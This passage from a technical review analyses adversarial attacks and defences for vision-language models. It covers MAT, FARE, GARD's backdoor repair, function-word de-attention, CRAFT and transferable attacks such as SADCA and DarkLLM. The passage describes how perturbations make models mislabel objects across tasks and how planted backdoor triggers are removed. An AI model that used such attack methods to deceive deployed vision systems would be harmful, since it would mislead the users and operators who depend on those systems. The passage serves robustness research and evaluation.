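These ranking experiments use only images, but CLIP's contrastive loss has the same kind of trivial solution. If all images and texts share one embedding, each of the $N$ texts in a batch gets probability $1/N$, and the loss is $\log_2 N$ bits per image (10 bits for a batch of 1,024 pairs) whatever the attacker does.

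ΔCLIP's adversarial training attacks this loss directly, yet its encoder did not collapse. Training favours the constant solution only if the loss under attack stays above that solution's loss, which is high when a contrastive loss includes thousands of competing texts. ΔCLIP also had far more data and computation than the ranking models, so its success does not show that the same objective would work in a short fine-tuning run.

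FARE avoids the problem in another way. Its loss increases with distance from the original encoder, so an encoder that gave all images the same embedding would have a high loss.

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also searches for the largest embedding shift, but does so to repair CLIP models in which an attacker has planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger in the image. Training pulls the shifted embedding back to the clean image's embedding, which it holds fixed during the step. The ordinary contrastive loss on clean image-text pairs keeps the embeddings of different images apart. The attack never maximises this contrastive loss, so it cannot push the loss above its value at collapse.

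GARD needs two searches, one over small changes to the whole image and one over a square patch. Zhang and Wang would keep only the altered image with the higher loss, but GARD trains on both and adds their losses. On a model whose trigger was spread over the image, the whole-image search raised the probability of the attacker's chosen class by 30.6 percentage points, and the patch search raised it by 0.03. On a model with a small patch as its trigger, the whole-image search raised it by 0.11 points and the patch search by 3.43. Wang and colleagues report that each loss was critical for removing one of these backdoors.

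## One defence adapted to three tasks

Multimodal adversarial training (MAT), the defence by Waseda and colleagues, applies the adversarial training used for classifiers to retrieval, grounding and captioning, and alters both the image and the text during training. The loss it attacks differs between some of the tasks, but the same attack is used to test it on all three.

*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, by Gan, Chen and colleagues, had already applied adversarial training to several vision-language tasks in 2020, but to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs. Its method, VILLA, perturbs either word embeddings or the features that an object detector extracts from image regions, one at a time. In every task, it searches for perturbations that raise a cross-entropy loss on that task's labels. On UNITER, then a leading model, VILLA raised R@1 for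 image search on Flickr30k from 72.5% to 74.7%, and grounding accuracy on RefCOCO+ from 83.7% to 84.3%. An attacker can normally change only pixels and words, so VILLA's perturbations need not match anything a deployed model would face.

### Altering the caption and then the photograph

MAT starts from the min-max formula for classifiers, with two perturbations instead of one. For an image $I$ and its caption $T$, the goal is

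$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\max_{\delta_I,\,\delta_T} L(I+\delta_I,\;T+\delta_T)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the model's ordinary training loss and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over training pairs. The budgets are 2/255 per pixel value and one replaced word. MAT makes the two changes in turn, as Co-Attack does. On CLIP, each training step has three parts:

1. **Caption:** BERT-Attack, an existing attack on text models, finds the words that matter most and has a language model suggest replacements. MAT picks the replacement that gives the altered caption $T'$ the lowest $\cos(E_I(I),E_T(T'))$.
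2. **Photograph:** two PGD steps of 1/255 each look for the altered photograph $I'$ with the lowest $\cos(E_I(I'),E_T(T'))$.
3. **Model:** an ordinary training step lowers the contrastive loss on the altered pairs.

Only the third part compares a pair with the rest of the batch.

### The loss for each task

The caption step is the same for every model and task. The other two parts vary as follows, according to a table in the paper's appendix:

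| Model and task | Loss that the altered image raises | Loss that training lowers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, retrieval | Negative cosine similarity | Contrastive |
| ALBEF and BLIP, retrieval | Contrastive plus matching | Contrastive plus matching |
| ALBEF, grounding | Contrastive plus matching | Contrastive plus matching |
| BLIP, captioning | Language-modelling | Language-modelling |

For ALBEF and BLIP, MAT attacks the same loss that the model trains on. This directly applies the method used for classifiers, and it worked without the collapse seen in image-ranking models.

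The paper's table and main text disagree about the sign of the caption objective. In the table, the caption step maximises cosine similarity, which would bring the altered caption closer to the photograph and make the example easier. The equation in the main text has a minus sign in front of the similarity, and the description of the method agrees with the equation, so the table is probably missing that sign.

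The contradiction about captioning is harder to resolve. The table lists only the language-modelling loss, but in the appendix text, BLIP's fine-tuning loss is the sum of the language-modelling and contrastive losses, and the attack maximises that sum. If the text is right, the captioning results do not test the language-modelling loss on its own.

For captioning, the table also includes a step that alters the caption, even though the caption is the model's output and an attacker can change only the image. If the altered caption is then used as the training target, the loss trains BLIP to write a word that may not fit the photograph.

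### Which parts of the search matter

Waseda and colleagues tested several versions of MAT with CLIP on Flickr30k. Each pair of figures in this table gives R@1 for caption search, then image search. The attack is SGA, a retrieval attack that alters a photograph against all its captions.

| Version | Unaltered inputs | Under SGA | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT | 83.7%, 67.5% | 37.5%, 24.8% | 8.79 |
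| Image moves away from its own original embedding | 90.6%, 76.5% | 16.2%, 11.6% | 8.45 |
| Caption moves away from its own original embedding | 83.4%, 66.8% | 33.3%, 22.8% | 8.74 |
| Random word edits instead of BERT-Attack | 86.2%, 71.5% | 35.5%, 22.5% | 3.58 |
| Ten PGD steps instead of two | 79.9%, 63.8% | 38.5%, 24.7% | 17.22 |
| Full contrastive loss in both searches | – | – | 460.7 |

Using CLIP's full loss takes 52 times as long, at 460.7 seconds per step. The 5,000 steps of training on Flickr30k would take almost four weeks instead of about 12 hours. The paper lists no robustness results for this version.

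The text search causes the delay because it would have to recompute a loss over many image-text pairs for each word it tries. An image attack needs only one backward pass per PGD step, so Waseda and colleagues consider it feasible for that attack to raise the full loss. None of their versions combines this with the faster text search, so it remains open whether CLIP's defence would improve if the image attack took the competing captions into account.

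Perturbing images to move their embeddings away from the originals, much as FARE does, gives less than half of MAT's robustness to SGA. This may be partly because the search used only two PGD steps, while FARE uses ten. The gradient of the embedding distance is zero at the unaltered image, so the search needs a random start and probably several steps to find a damaging direction. Similarity to the caption gives a useful gradient from the first step. A run with ten steps would show whether the embedding objective is that much worse for retrieval.

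The results for text are more surprising, because random edits, which swap, insert, delete or replace words without regard to the model's loss, do almost as well as a search. Waseda and colleagues built a retrieval version of the TeCoA defence, TeCoA-ITR, as a baseline. It makes ten PGD steps against the unaltered caption and trains both encoders, so it is essentially MAT with ten steps and no altered text. Under SGA it scored 27.5% on caption search and 17.6% on image search. Adding random edits raised these scores to 36.0% and 23.7%, and replacing the random edits with BERT-Attack raised them to 38.5% and 24.7%. Random edits thus provided over three quarters of the improvement on caption search and an even larger share on image search, so most of what MAT gains from altered text seems to require no inner maximisation.

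Small differences between versions mean little, because the paper reports both 37.5% and 36.4% on caption search for the standard version of MAT, in different tables. That gap is as large as the gain from ten PGD steps. Altering the image before the text also makes no clear difference (36.3% and 24.6%).

### Retrieval

MAT clearly improves retrieval under SGA. The table shows R@1 for caption search and image search. The MAT+ version trains on all five human captions of each photograph instead of one.

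| Model and dataset | No defence | TeCoA-ITR | MAT | MAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 0.6%, 0.6% | 27.5%, 17.6% | 36.4%, 24.9% | 45.6%, 32.2% |
| CLIP, COCO | 0.1%, 0.1% | 9.6%, 6.2% | 17.7%, 12.3% | 21.3%, 14.5% |
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | 2.5%, 1.3% | 35.5%, 21.9% | 47.1%, 32.9% | 52.9%, 38.8% |
| ALBEF, COCO | 1.0%, 0.7% | 14.2%, 9.5% | 31.2%, 21.2% | 36.2%, 23.5% |
| BLIP, COCO | 1.2%, 1.1% | 20.2%, 13.9% | 31.3%, 21.0% | 35.6%, 25.7% |

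FARE, which trains only the image encoder, scored 27.1% and 21.0% with CLIP on Flickr30k and 9.1% and 6.9% on COCO.

With CLIP, MAT's advantage over TeCoA-ITR comes from its resistance to text attacks. When an attack changes only the photograph, the two are practically equal on Flickr30k (77.4% for MAT and 77.7% for TeCoA-ITR on caption search). When only the caption changes, MAT leads by 72.2% to 64.7%. However, the undefended model scores 75.4% under the same text attack, because it starts from a much higher 92.1% before the attack. In this case, MAT would not benefit a service whose users can alter only text.

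SGA is a favourable test for MAT because both search for changes that make the photograph and its text less similar. MAT also beats TeCoA-ITR under Co-Attack, but unlike the more recent HQA-VLAttack, neither SGA nor Co-Attack makes wrong captions more similar to the photograph.

Training on altered captions could also teach a model to ignore single words that matter, such as colours. The scores on unaltered inputs show little sign of this. With CLIP on Flickr30k, MAT scored 84.6% on caption search and 67.7% on image search, against 83.1% and 68.2% for TeCoA-ITR. But a model can usually find the right photograph among 1,000 without using every word of the caption, so a gallery of photographs that differ in only one described detail would be a better test.

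### Several captions for each photograph

Ordinary MAT uses only the first of each photograph's five captions. Waseda and colleagues set it up this way because image-text data collected from the web usually has one text per image. They argue that a single caption only partly describes a photograph, so training on one fixed pair poorly represents the many texts that could match the image.

MAT+ adds new captions or new images to each pair. Its strongest text version uses the four human-written captions that MAT leaves out. On Flickr30k with CLIP, these captions improved caption retrieval under the SGA attack by 9.2 points. Four captions written by InternVL, a multimodal model, improved it by 3.9 points, and random edits of the original caption improved it by 2.7.

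Additional images helped less reliably. Images that Stable Diffusion generated from the caption raised CLIP's score on Flickr30k by 1.5 points but lowered ALBEF's score on COCO by 5.9. Starting from the original photograph worked better, raising the two scores by 2.9 and 2.0 points. According to Waseda and colleagues, useful additions must match the other half of the pair, differ enough from the original and still resemble the original data as a whole. The generated images are varied but look too unlike real photographs.

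Training with several captions also suits retrieval, where each photograph has more than one correct caption. If training uses one caption per photograph, its attacks only push the image away from versions of that caption, while SGA pushes it away from all five. MAT+ uses several captions to vary the direction of the attack from one training step to the next, so the model may learn to keep the photograph close to more of its correct captions.

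A controlled experiment suggests that the amount of data matters more than the one-to-many pairing. Waseda and colleagues added 60,000 altered images and 60,000 new captions to 30,000 COCO pairs in two ways. One version joined each new image to a new caption, giving 60,000 more one-to-one pairs. The other matched the new items with the originals, so that each original had several partners. A third version used 90,000 real pairs. The results below assume that the paper's table reverses the labels of the two search directions, as a comparison with its other tables suggests.

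| Training data | Caption search, unaltered | Caption search, SGA | Image search, SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 pairs | 45.0% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| With additions, one-to-one | 50.2% | 15.5% | 10.6% |
| With additions, one-to-many | 54.6% | 16.3% | 11.4% |
| 90,000 real pairs | 53.9% | 16.1% | 11.8% |

Waseda and colleagues conclude that one-to-many pairing brings "substantially larger gains" than adding the same data one-to-one. That is fair for unaltered inputs, where the pairing adds 4.4 points. Under the SGA attack it adds only 0.8, while the additional data alone adds 4.7 on caption search. The one-to-many model also keeps 30% of its score on unaltered inputs, against 31% for the one-to-one model.

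Less repetition could explain much of the benefit of additional data. With batches of 128 pairs, 5,000 training steps go through Flickr30k's 29,000 pairs about 22 times. COCO has almost four times as many training photographs, so 10,000 steps make only about 11 passes. If MAT+ kept the same number of steps, using five captions per photograph would repeat each pair a fifth as often, and this should help more on Flickr30k, where pairs were repeated more often. CLIP's caption search did improve more on Flickr30k, by 9.2 points compared with 3.6 on COCO.

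### Grounding with the retrieval defence

MAT's defence for grounding is not adapted to grounding at all. ALBEF trains on COCO photographs and captions exactly as it does for retrieval, with the same attack. It then answers grounding questions with the heatmap method, which ranks ready-made boxes. Neither the attack nor the training step involves a box. Accuracy on RefCOCO+ was as follows:

| Training | Validation, unaltered | Validation, SGA | Test A, SGA | Test B, SGA |
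|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.2% | 32.9% | 36.3% | 29.6% |
| TeCoA-ITR | 49.6% | 38.8% | 44.8% | 32.9% |
| MAT | 48.8% | 40.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| MAT+, human captions | 50.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% | 35.7% |
| MAT+, InternVL captions | 51.0% | 43.2% | 48.1% | 37.1% |

Waseda and colleagues call MAT the most effective method here too, but it beats TeCoA-ITR on only two of the three splits, by 1.6 and 2.2 points, and trails by 0.6 points on the third. MAT keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy on that third split (83% against 81%), so it trails because its clean accuracy is lower.

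Captions from InternVL help grounding more than human captions do, whereas human captions usually help more in retrieval. Waseda and colleagues prompted InternVL to describe the main object and the background separately, and they think this breadth helps the model find objects in different parts of a photograph. If so, the only gain specific to grounding comes from the text of the captions, not from the loss.

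SGA is a poor test of grounding robustness. It reduces the undefended ALBEF's caption search score on COCO from 69.9% to 1.0%, but the same kind of attack leaves the model with two thirds of its grounding accuracy on the validation split. SGA's loss does not reward raising a wrong box's average heatmap value above the right one's.

RefCOCO+ also takes its photographs from COCO's training set, on which these models were fine-tuned, so the fine-tuning data for all of them probably included many of the test photographs. This overlap may make all the defences look more robust than they would be on new photographs, but it doesn't favour one defence over another.

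### Captioning under an attack without a caption loss

Captioning is the task for which MAT changes its loss most, and there it loses to FARE. Waseda and colleagues tested BLIP on COCO photographs altered by SGA:

| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| FARE | 23.6 | 77.8 |
| MAT | 21.8 | 74.4 |
| MAT+, human captions | 25.3 | 83.6 |

They attribute FARE's lead to captioning taking only an image as input, which gives a defence against altered text no advantage. BLIP may also have learned some wrong words from the altered captions. The test itself may suit FARE, because SGA attacks the image's embedding, which is close to what FARE trains against, while MAT trains at least partly on a language-modelling loss that SGA does not use.

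The additional captions raised CIDEr by 9.2 points and put MAT+ ahead of FARE, but this may have little to do with robustness. A model trained on five captions per photograph should write more typical sentences, which CIDEr rewards, even without an attack. The comparison doesn't include scores on unaltered images, so it is unclear how much of the gain would appear without an attack.

The undefended BLIP still scored 35.5 under SGA, which suggests that SGA is weak against captioning. In the Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning experiments, a staged attack on the language-modelling loss reduced LLaVA's average score to 5.9 at the same image budget. LLaVA is a different model, so the gap shows only that much stronger attacks on captioners exist.

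The grounding and captioning figures therefore do not measure resistance to attacks built for those tasks. They also do not show whether changing the loss helped, because no experiment trains the same model on two different losses. One could test this by training BLIP for captioning twice, raising the language-modelling loss in one run and lowering image-caption similarity in the other, then testing both models with the staged caption attack.

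### Altering one side of a pair at a time

MAT may not have been the first defence against attacks on both image and text, although Waseda and colleagues still call their work pioneering in the 2026 conference version. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) also claim the first comprehensive study of defences against image, text and multimodal attacks. Their method, multimodal contrastive adversarial training (MMCoA), fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders.

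Waseda and colleagues limit their claim to "VL tasks", meaning tasks such as retrieval. MMCoA mainly concerns classification, where the text is "This is a photo of a" followed by a class name. But Zhou and colleagues also test it on COCO retrieval under Co-Attack, so the limit does little to separate MAT from MMCoA. MAT's experiments do not include MMCoA as a baseline.

The two methods disagree about what the model should learn from altered inputs. MMCoA pairs every altered item with an unaltered one:

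$$L=\tfrac12\,L_{\mathrm{con}}(I',T)+\tfrac12\,L_{\mathrm{con}}(I,T')$$

Zhou and colleagues argue that matching an altered image with an altered text gives the model no useful guidance, since both are wrong. MAT trains on such pairs and still works well on retrieval. Its pairs may also suit a deployed search engine better, since the engine may face both changes at once. MMCoA has the advantage that the model always has either a reliable image or a reliable text to learn from. Training a model each way on the same captions would show which advantage matters more.

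When Zhou and colleagues attacked both the image and the prompt on ImageNet, with an image budget of 1/255, MMCoA kept 30.0% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for TeCoA. Training with either half of the loss alone gave less than 10%, so the model needed to learn from both altered images and altered texts. However, the text attack usually replaces the class name in the prompt, which an attacker could rarely do in a real classifier because the operator writes the prompts.

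The gain almost disappeared in retrieval. With models trained on ImageNet, R@1 on COCO under Co-Attack was 13.2% for MMCoA and 10.9% for TeCoA in caption search, and 7.4% for both in image search. On the same dataset and under the same attack, MAT beat TeCoA-ITR by 10.1 points in caption search and 7.0 in image search. The experiments differ in image encoder, training budget and form of the loss, but the most obvious difference is that MAT was trained on COCO captions. Training a model to withstand changes to class names apparently does little to help it withstand changes to whole sentences.

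Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit in classification. When they trained on ImageNet and tested on other datasets, no method made CLIP much more robust to text attacks.

### Subtracting the function words

A defence from December 2025 makes the same change to the network for retrieval and grounding but defines a successful attack separately for each task. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) suspected that words such as "the" and "of" make cross-modal attacks easier. These words carry little meaning, so an attacker may find it easier to move an image towards them than towards a word like "dog".

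Their method, Function-word De-Attention (FDA), changes the attention between words and image patches in the joint encoder of models such as ALBEF. FDA computes the attention output $A$ as usual, then computes it twice more from the function words alone. It scales one of these results across the image patches ($A_t$) and the other across the words ($A_v$), and subtracts them:

$$\hat A=\min\{A-G(A_t),\;A-G(A_v)\}$$

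where $G$ controls the strength of the subtraction. It worked best in the first one or two layers. The model then goes through ordinary fine-tuning with no attacked examples, so this defence has no inner maximisation. CLIP cannot use it because it has no joint encoder.

In retrieval, a targeted attack on a photograph succeeds if the photograph appears at the top of the results for a chosen caption, or if the chosen caption appears there when the photograph is the query. Tian and colleagues average the success rate for the first result with the rate for the first five. In grounding, the attack succeeds if the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with a target box. The target box belongs to another object or, if the image has only one object, lies in the top left corner.

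The table gives the success of targeted attacks on image search on Flickr30k at 2/255. The "masked" attack hides the function words while computing the perturbation, to get around FDA.

| Model | No defence, APGD | No defence, masked | FDA, APGD | FDA, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 14.7% | 65.9% | 12.4% | 58.7% |
| TCL | 70.6% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 68.5% |
| BLIP | 63.3% | 50.2% | 19.0% | 41.0% |

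Tian and colleagues report relative reductions in attack success of 18%, 13% and 53% for the three models, averaged over several attacks, some of them weak. An attacker would choose the most effective attack, and by that measure FDA lowers success by 7 percentage points on ALBEF, 2 on TCL and 22 on BLIP.

The results for the undefended ALBEF also fit the explanation poorly. If function words were the main weakness, hiding them from the attacker should make the attack less effective, but it made the attack more than four times as successful.

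For grounding, the paper reports that FDA removes over 90% of attack success, but attacks on the undefended ALBEF succeeded only 4% to 12% of the time. FDA lowered this to between 0% and 2.4% and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered inputs. Targeted attacks on ALBEF are hard even without a defence because it can choose only among boxes that a detector has proposed. It cannot select a target in an empty corner unless the detector proposed a box there.

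Untargeted attacks do more damage, and FDA helps less against them. Tian and colleagues retrained the models with TeCoA or FARE, each with and without FDA. On grounding at 4/255, adding FDA to FARE lowered APGD's average success from 16.7% to 15.2%. On retrieval with ALBEF, it fell from 75.8% to 74.8%.

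## One perturbation against several tasks

Models for different tasks often use the same image encoder or start from the same pretrained one. An attack that corrupts the encoder's output might therefore work against captions, boxes and rankings without a separate loss for each. The embedding attack on MiniGPT-v2 supports this idea, since it displaced more boxes than the attack on the text of the coordinates. The classifier attacks on captioners are evidence against it, because they fooled Inception-v3 every time but usually failed to control the caption.

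### Changing one object in four tasks

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, tested the idea on unified models, single networks that perform whichever task the instruction names. Their benchmark, CrossVLAD, contains 3,000 COCO photographs. In each one, the attacker has to make the model mistake a particular object for something else, such as a cat for a dog, in four tasks with a single perturbation:

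- **Captioning:** the caption mentions the new category and not the old one.
- **Detection:** when the model lists all the objects, one of them has the new category and a box whose IoU with the original object's box is above 0.6.
- **Region categorisation:** given the object's box, the model names the new category.
- **Localisation:** asked to find the new category, the model returns a box whose IoU with the original object's box is above 0.6.

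The photographs contain nothing from the new category, and the chosen object fills between 10% and 50% of the image. The detection test does not require the old object to disappear, so a model that reports both a cat and a dog in the same place still counts as fooled.

If $S$ is 1 when the attack succeeds on a task and 0 otherwise, the attacker wants to maximise

$$S_{\mathrm{cap}}\cdot S_{\mathrm{det}}\cdot S_{\mathrm{reg}}\cdot S_{\mathrm{loc}}$$

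A single failure makes the product zero. Like the zero-one loss of a classifier, it has no useful gradient, so the attacker needs a substitute. Adding up the model's losses on the four tasks would be an obvious choice, but the attack in the paper, CRAFT, uses none of them. It takes the encoder's features $F_R$ for the patches that cover the object and compares them with the text embeddings of category names:

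$$L=\max\{0,\ \cos(F_R,E_{\mathrm{neg}})-\cos(F_R,E_{\mathrm{pos}})+\tau\}$$

$E_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is the embedding of the new category's name, $E_{\mathrm{neg}}$ stands for the names of the other categories, and the margin $\tau$ is 0.9. Lowering this loss makes the cat's features more similar to the word "dog" than to "cat". (The update rule printed in the paper would raise the loss, so it is probably missing a minus sign.)

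With such a large margin, the loss may never reach zero, in which case the search runs until it reaches its step limit. For example, if the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the features' similarity to one can exceed their similarity to the other by at most 0.894.

### How often all four tasks fail together

The table shows attack success rates on Florence-2, one of the unified models. The attacker has full access to the model, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 100 PGD steps. Each of the first four attacks lowers Florence-2's loss on a target answer for one task. Without an attack, Florence-2 met each success criterion on less than 1% of the photographs.

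| Loss used by the attack | Captioning | Detection | Region categorisation | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Detection | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% |
| Region categorisation | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| Localisation | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% |
| Object features (CRAFT) | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 47.1% |

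Joint success can't exceed the lowest of the four single-task rates, which for CRAFT is 56.5%. CRAFT fooled all four tasks together on twice as many photographs as the 23.8% expected if success on one task were independent of success on the others. When CRAFT fooled detection, it also fooled the other three tasks 83% of the time.

Shared features would explain this clustering, but so would some photographs being easier to attack than others. Zhao and colleagues found that changing an object into a similar one, such as one animal into another, generally succeeded more often than changing it into something unrelated. Such an easy change is likely to succeed in all four tasks at once.

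CRAFT also had the highest joint success on two other unified models, but the figures for one of them, UnifiedIO-2, cannot all be right. The single-task rates add up to an average of 2.40 successes per photograph, while the reported rates for fooling all four tasks (48.5%) and at least three (65.2%) imply an average of at least 2.44.

### Why some task losses carry over

The attack on the region-categorisation loss came within 5.1 points of CRAFT's joint success, so one task's ordinary loss did almost as well as a loss designed for all four tasks. According to the paper, each single-task attack was the best on its own task, but CRAFT beat the region-categorisation attack on region categorisation by 14.6 points.

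The attack on the captioning loss transferred poorly to the other tasks, although Florence-2 uses the same parameters for every task and writes every answer as a sequence of tokens. Sharing an encoder is evidently not enough for an attack to transfer well. A change anywhere in the photograph might make the caption mention a dog, and the model can return the right box for "dog" without mistaking the cat for a dog. The region-categorisation loss requires the model to recognise the object itself as a dog, which the other tasks also depend on.

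An ablation supports this explanation. When CRAFT used features of the whole image instead of the object's patches, joint success fell from 47.1% to 15.0%. Removing the other categories' names from the loss lowered it only to 46.0%. Targeting the object's patches therefore matters much more than contrasting the new name with the others.

Zhao and colleagues did not test an attack on the sum of the four task losses, so their results don't show that attacking shared features works better than attacking a combination of task losses.

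### From retrieval to grounding and captioning

CRAFT attacks one model that performs all four tasks. A harder test is to make a perturbation for retrieval and try it on separate grounding and captioning models. Two papers from 2026 report this test and describe the results in opposite terms.

In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) use HRA, a universal attack that adds the same pattern to every image. For text, it inserts a word found to be disruptive across the whole dataset. The image pattern moves each image's embedding away from its original position and from the caption's embedding. To avoid fitting the surrogate too closely, each step also uses the previous gradient and gradients from a few steps ahead. Zhang, Bai and Huang found "notably reduced transferability" to the other tasks.

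Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, compute a separate perturbation for each photograph. Like HQA-VLAttack, their attack, SADCA, makes the photograph match its own captions less and the captions of other photographs more. It alternates five times between altering the text and altering the image. They call its transfer to grounding and captioning "strong".

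In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the same two tests for their attack, DeBias-Attack, with the same clean scores as SADCA. The table shows grounding accuracy on the RefCOCO+ validation set and CIDEr on COCO, with ALBEF as the surrogate in every row. ETU is an older universal attack that changes only the image.

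| Attack | Budget | Grounding, clean | Grounding, attacked | Share lost | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, attacked | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETU | 12/255 | 51.2% | 45.5% | 11% | 131.4 | 109.3 | 17% |
| HRA | 12/255 | 51.2% | 31.6% | 38% | 131.4 | 108.2 | 18% |
| SADCA | 8/255 | 58.5% | 46.8% | 20% | 133.3 | 50.3 | 62% |
| DeBias-Attack | 8/255 | 58.5% | 44.3% | 24% | 133.3 | 56.3 | 58% |

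On grounding, HRA removed 38% of the accuracy and SADCA removed 20%, even though HRA's transfer is described as "reduced" and SADCA's as "strong". On captioning, SADCA did have the larger effect, as these descriptions suggest.

The attacks are so unlike each other that neither difference is a contradiction. HRA seems to have changed the query phrase as well as the image in the grounding test, since two variants that differ only in which word they replace got different scores. ETU did not change the phrase and removed only 11% of the accuracy, so much of HRA's effect on grounding probably comes from the changed words, which can also change the right answer. HRA did hardly better than ETU on captioning, where there is no query phrase to change. SADCA fits its perturbation to each photograph, so its advantage on captions is expected, although its budget was smaller.

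The two groups also use different baselines. Zhang and colleagues compare HRA's grounding results with its retrieval results, where it succeeded on 91.8% of caption searches against ALBEF. Li and colleagues compare SADCA with earlier attacks, all of which did less damage. By Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SADCA's transfer to grounding is also notably reduced, because it succeeded on every caption search against ALBEF but left four fifths of the model's grounding accuracy intact.

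Zheng and colleagues cut ALBEF's grounding accuracy by about 22 points, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, by raising the matching loss that its grounding relies on. SADCA caused about half that drop with a budget of 8/255. The choice of loss explains only part of the difference, because the matching-loss attack also had access to the grounding model's own gradients.

The size of these drops is hard to judge because none of the three papers reports how often ALBEF would pick the right box by chance if its heatmap were useless.

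### Removing what is specific to the surrogate

Yu and colleagues attribute poor transfer to parts of a perturbation that exploit only the surrogate. To estimate these parts, they also attack an image with almost no content, the average of all the photographs in the dataset plus slight noise. If $g$ is the gradient of the ordinary attack and $r$ the gradient obtained with this second perturbation, the corrected direction is

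$$g'=g-\beta\,\frac{\max(\langle g,r\rangle,0)}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

with $\beta=0.9$. For example, if $g=(3,1)$ and $r=(1,0)$, then $g'=(0.3,1)$. The correction removes most of the component that the two gradients share and leaves the rest alone.

In caption searches with ALBEF as the surrogate, the correction raised the attack's success rate against CLIP with a transformer image encoder from 56.9% to 70.1%. It hardly changed the rate against TCL (93.3% before, 91.9% after). This makes sense because TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF, so it may well share weaknesses specific to ALBEF.

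DeBias-Attack damaged grounding more than SADCA did, but damaged captions less. This suggests that an attack's effect on each task depends on more than the overall damage to shared features. The evidence is weak, because DeBias-Attack leads by 2.5 points on grounding and the two papers' results for an older attack that both tested differ by 1.4 points.

Both groups also tried their altered images on large multimodal models, but their measures of success are doubtful. Yu and colleagues asked for a description and counted the attack as successful if the description's CLIP similarity to the image was below the average for unaltered inputs. About half of the descriptions of unaltered images should also fall below that average, so it isn't clear what the reported rates of 67.5% on GPT-4o and 10.5% on BLIP-2 measure. Li and colleagues asked whether the picture showed what an altered caption described.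 Success on GPT-5 rose from 23.9% without an attack to 78.6%, but the attack had replaced a word in the caption, so "no" may often have been the right answer.

### Attacking the image encoder alone

DarkLLM's untargeted attack comes closest to a pure test of the shared-encoder idea, because its training loss doesn't involve text or a specific task. Sun and colleagues train it to lower the cosine similarity between an image's original and altered embeddings on a pool of CLIP encoders.

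The attack succeeded 76.5% of the time on average in image classification, 62.9% in caption search, 59.3% in image search and 19.3% in captioning on COCO. These rates aren't directly comparable because each task defines success differently. CLIP can't write captions, so the drop from retrieval to captioning reflects a change of model as well as task.

The language model that controls DarkLLM probably does not explain why the attack works. Sun and colleagues took the idea of a large pool of surrogates from X-Transfer, an earlier attack that scored 76.5% on classification, 59.7% on caption search and 21.0% on captioning.

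TRM-UAP, another attack in the same comparison, uses a perturbation built on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. It succeeded on 30.0% of caption searches, 6.6% of COCO captions and 10.0% of Flickr30k captions. DarkLLM succeeded on 19.0% of Flickr30k captions. Although TRM-UAP's perturbation was built without a vision-language model, it had roughly a third to a half of DarkLLM's effect on captions.

DarkLLM uses a separate loss to attack SAM, a model that outlines objects in an image. This loss pushes every predicted outline towards being empty. DarkLLM also has a separate perturbation generator for each type of attack. When Sun and colleagues trained all the attack types together, the untargeted attacks improved much faster than the targeted ones and made those considerably less effective.

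### Three explanations of partial transfer

If two models encode an image in the same way, features that mislead one should mislead the other. The experiments with HRA offer some support for this. They include four universal attacks that change only the image, each built once on ALBEF and once on CLIP. In visual grounding with ALBEF, the ALBEF versions lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on average and the CLIP versions by 1.9. The ALBEF versions also did more damage to BLIP's captions, but the difference was proportionally smaller (17.2 points of CIDEr against 10.9). However, the patterns built on CLIP had to be enlarged from 224 to 384 pixels for ALBEF, which may have weakened them.

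Two models with the same architecture can also have quite different encoders after fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues built ETU's pattern for ALBEF retrieval, it succeeded on 83.0% of caption searches. A pattern built for ALBEF grounding succeeded on only 16.0% of the same searches. Both patterns attacked retrieval, so a difference in the task's output cannot explain the drop, but the surrogates were fine-tuned differently and the patterns were built from different images.

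ALBEF's retrieval and grounding can share a training loss, so an attack that makes an image and its text seem unrelated could disrupt both tasks, regardless of its effect on other features. The damage to BLIP's captions doesn't rule this out, because BLIP is pretrained with contrastive and matching losses as well as a language-modelling loss.

A perturbation of 8/255 or 12/255 might simply make photographs harder for any model to read. Random noise seems an unlikely cause, since Malik and colleagues found that it had little effect on LLaVA's captions for otherwise unaltered images. Patterns that disturb most image networks are a more plausible cause, and the GoogLeNet result suggests that such patterns exist.

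### The missing control

To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the encoder and the loss independently, with the same photographs, budget and number of steps throughout. Researchers could freeze one encoder and train two models on top of it with different losses. They could then train a second encoder from a different starting point with the same loss as one of those models. The explanations predict different results on a grounding or captioning model:

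| Source of the perturbation | Shared encoder | Shared loss | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same encoder, different loss | Large drop | Small drop | Large drop |
| Different encoder, same loss | Small drop | Large drop | Large drop |
| Ordinary image classifier | Small drop | Small drop | Large drop |
| Random noise that uses the full budget | No drop | No drop | Some drop, if structure does not matter |

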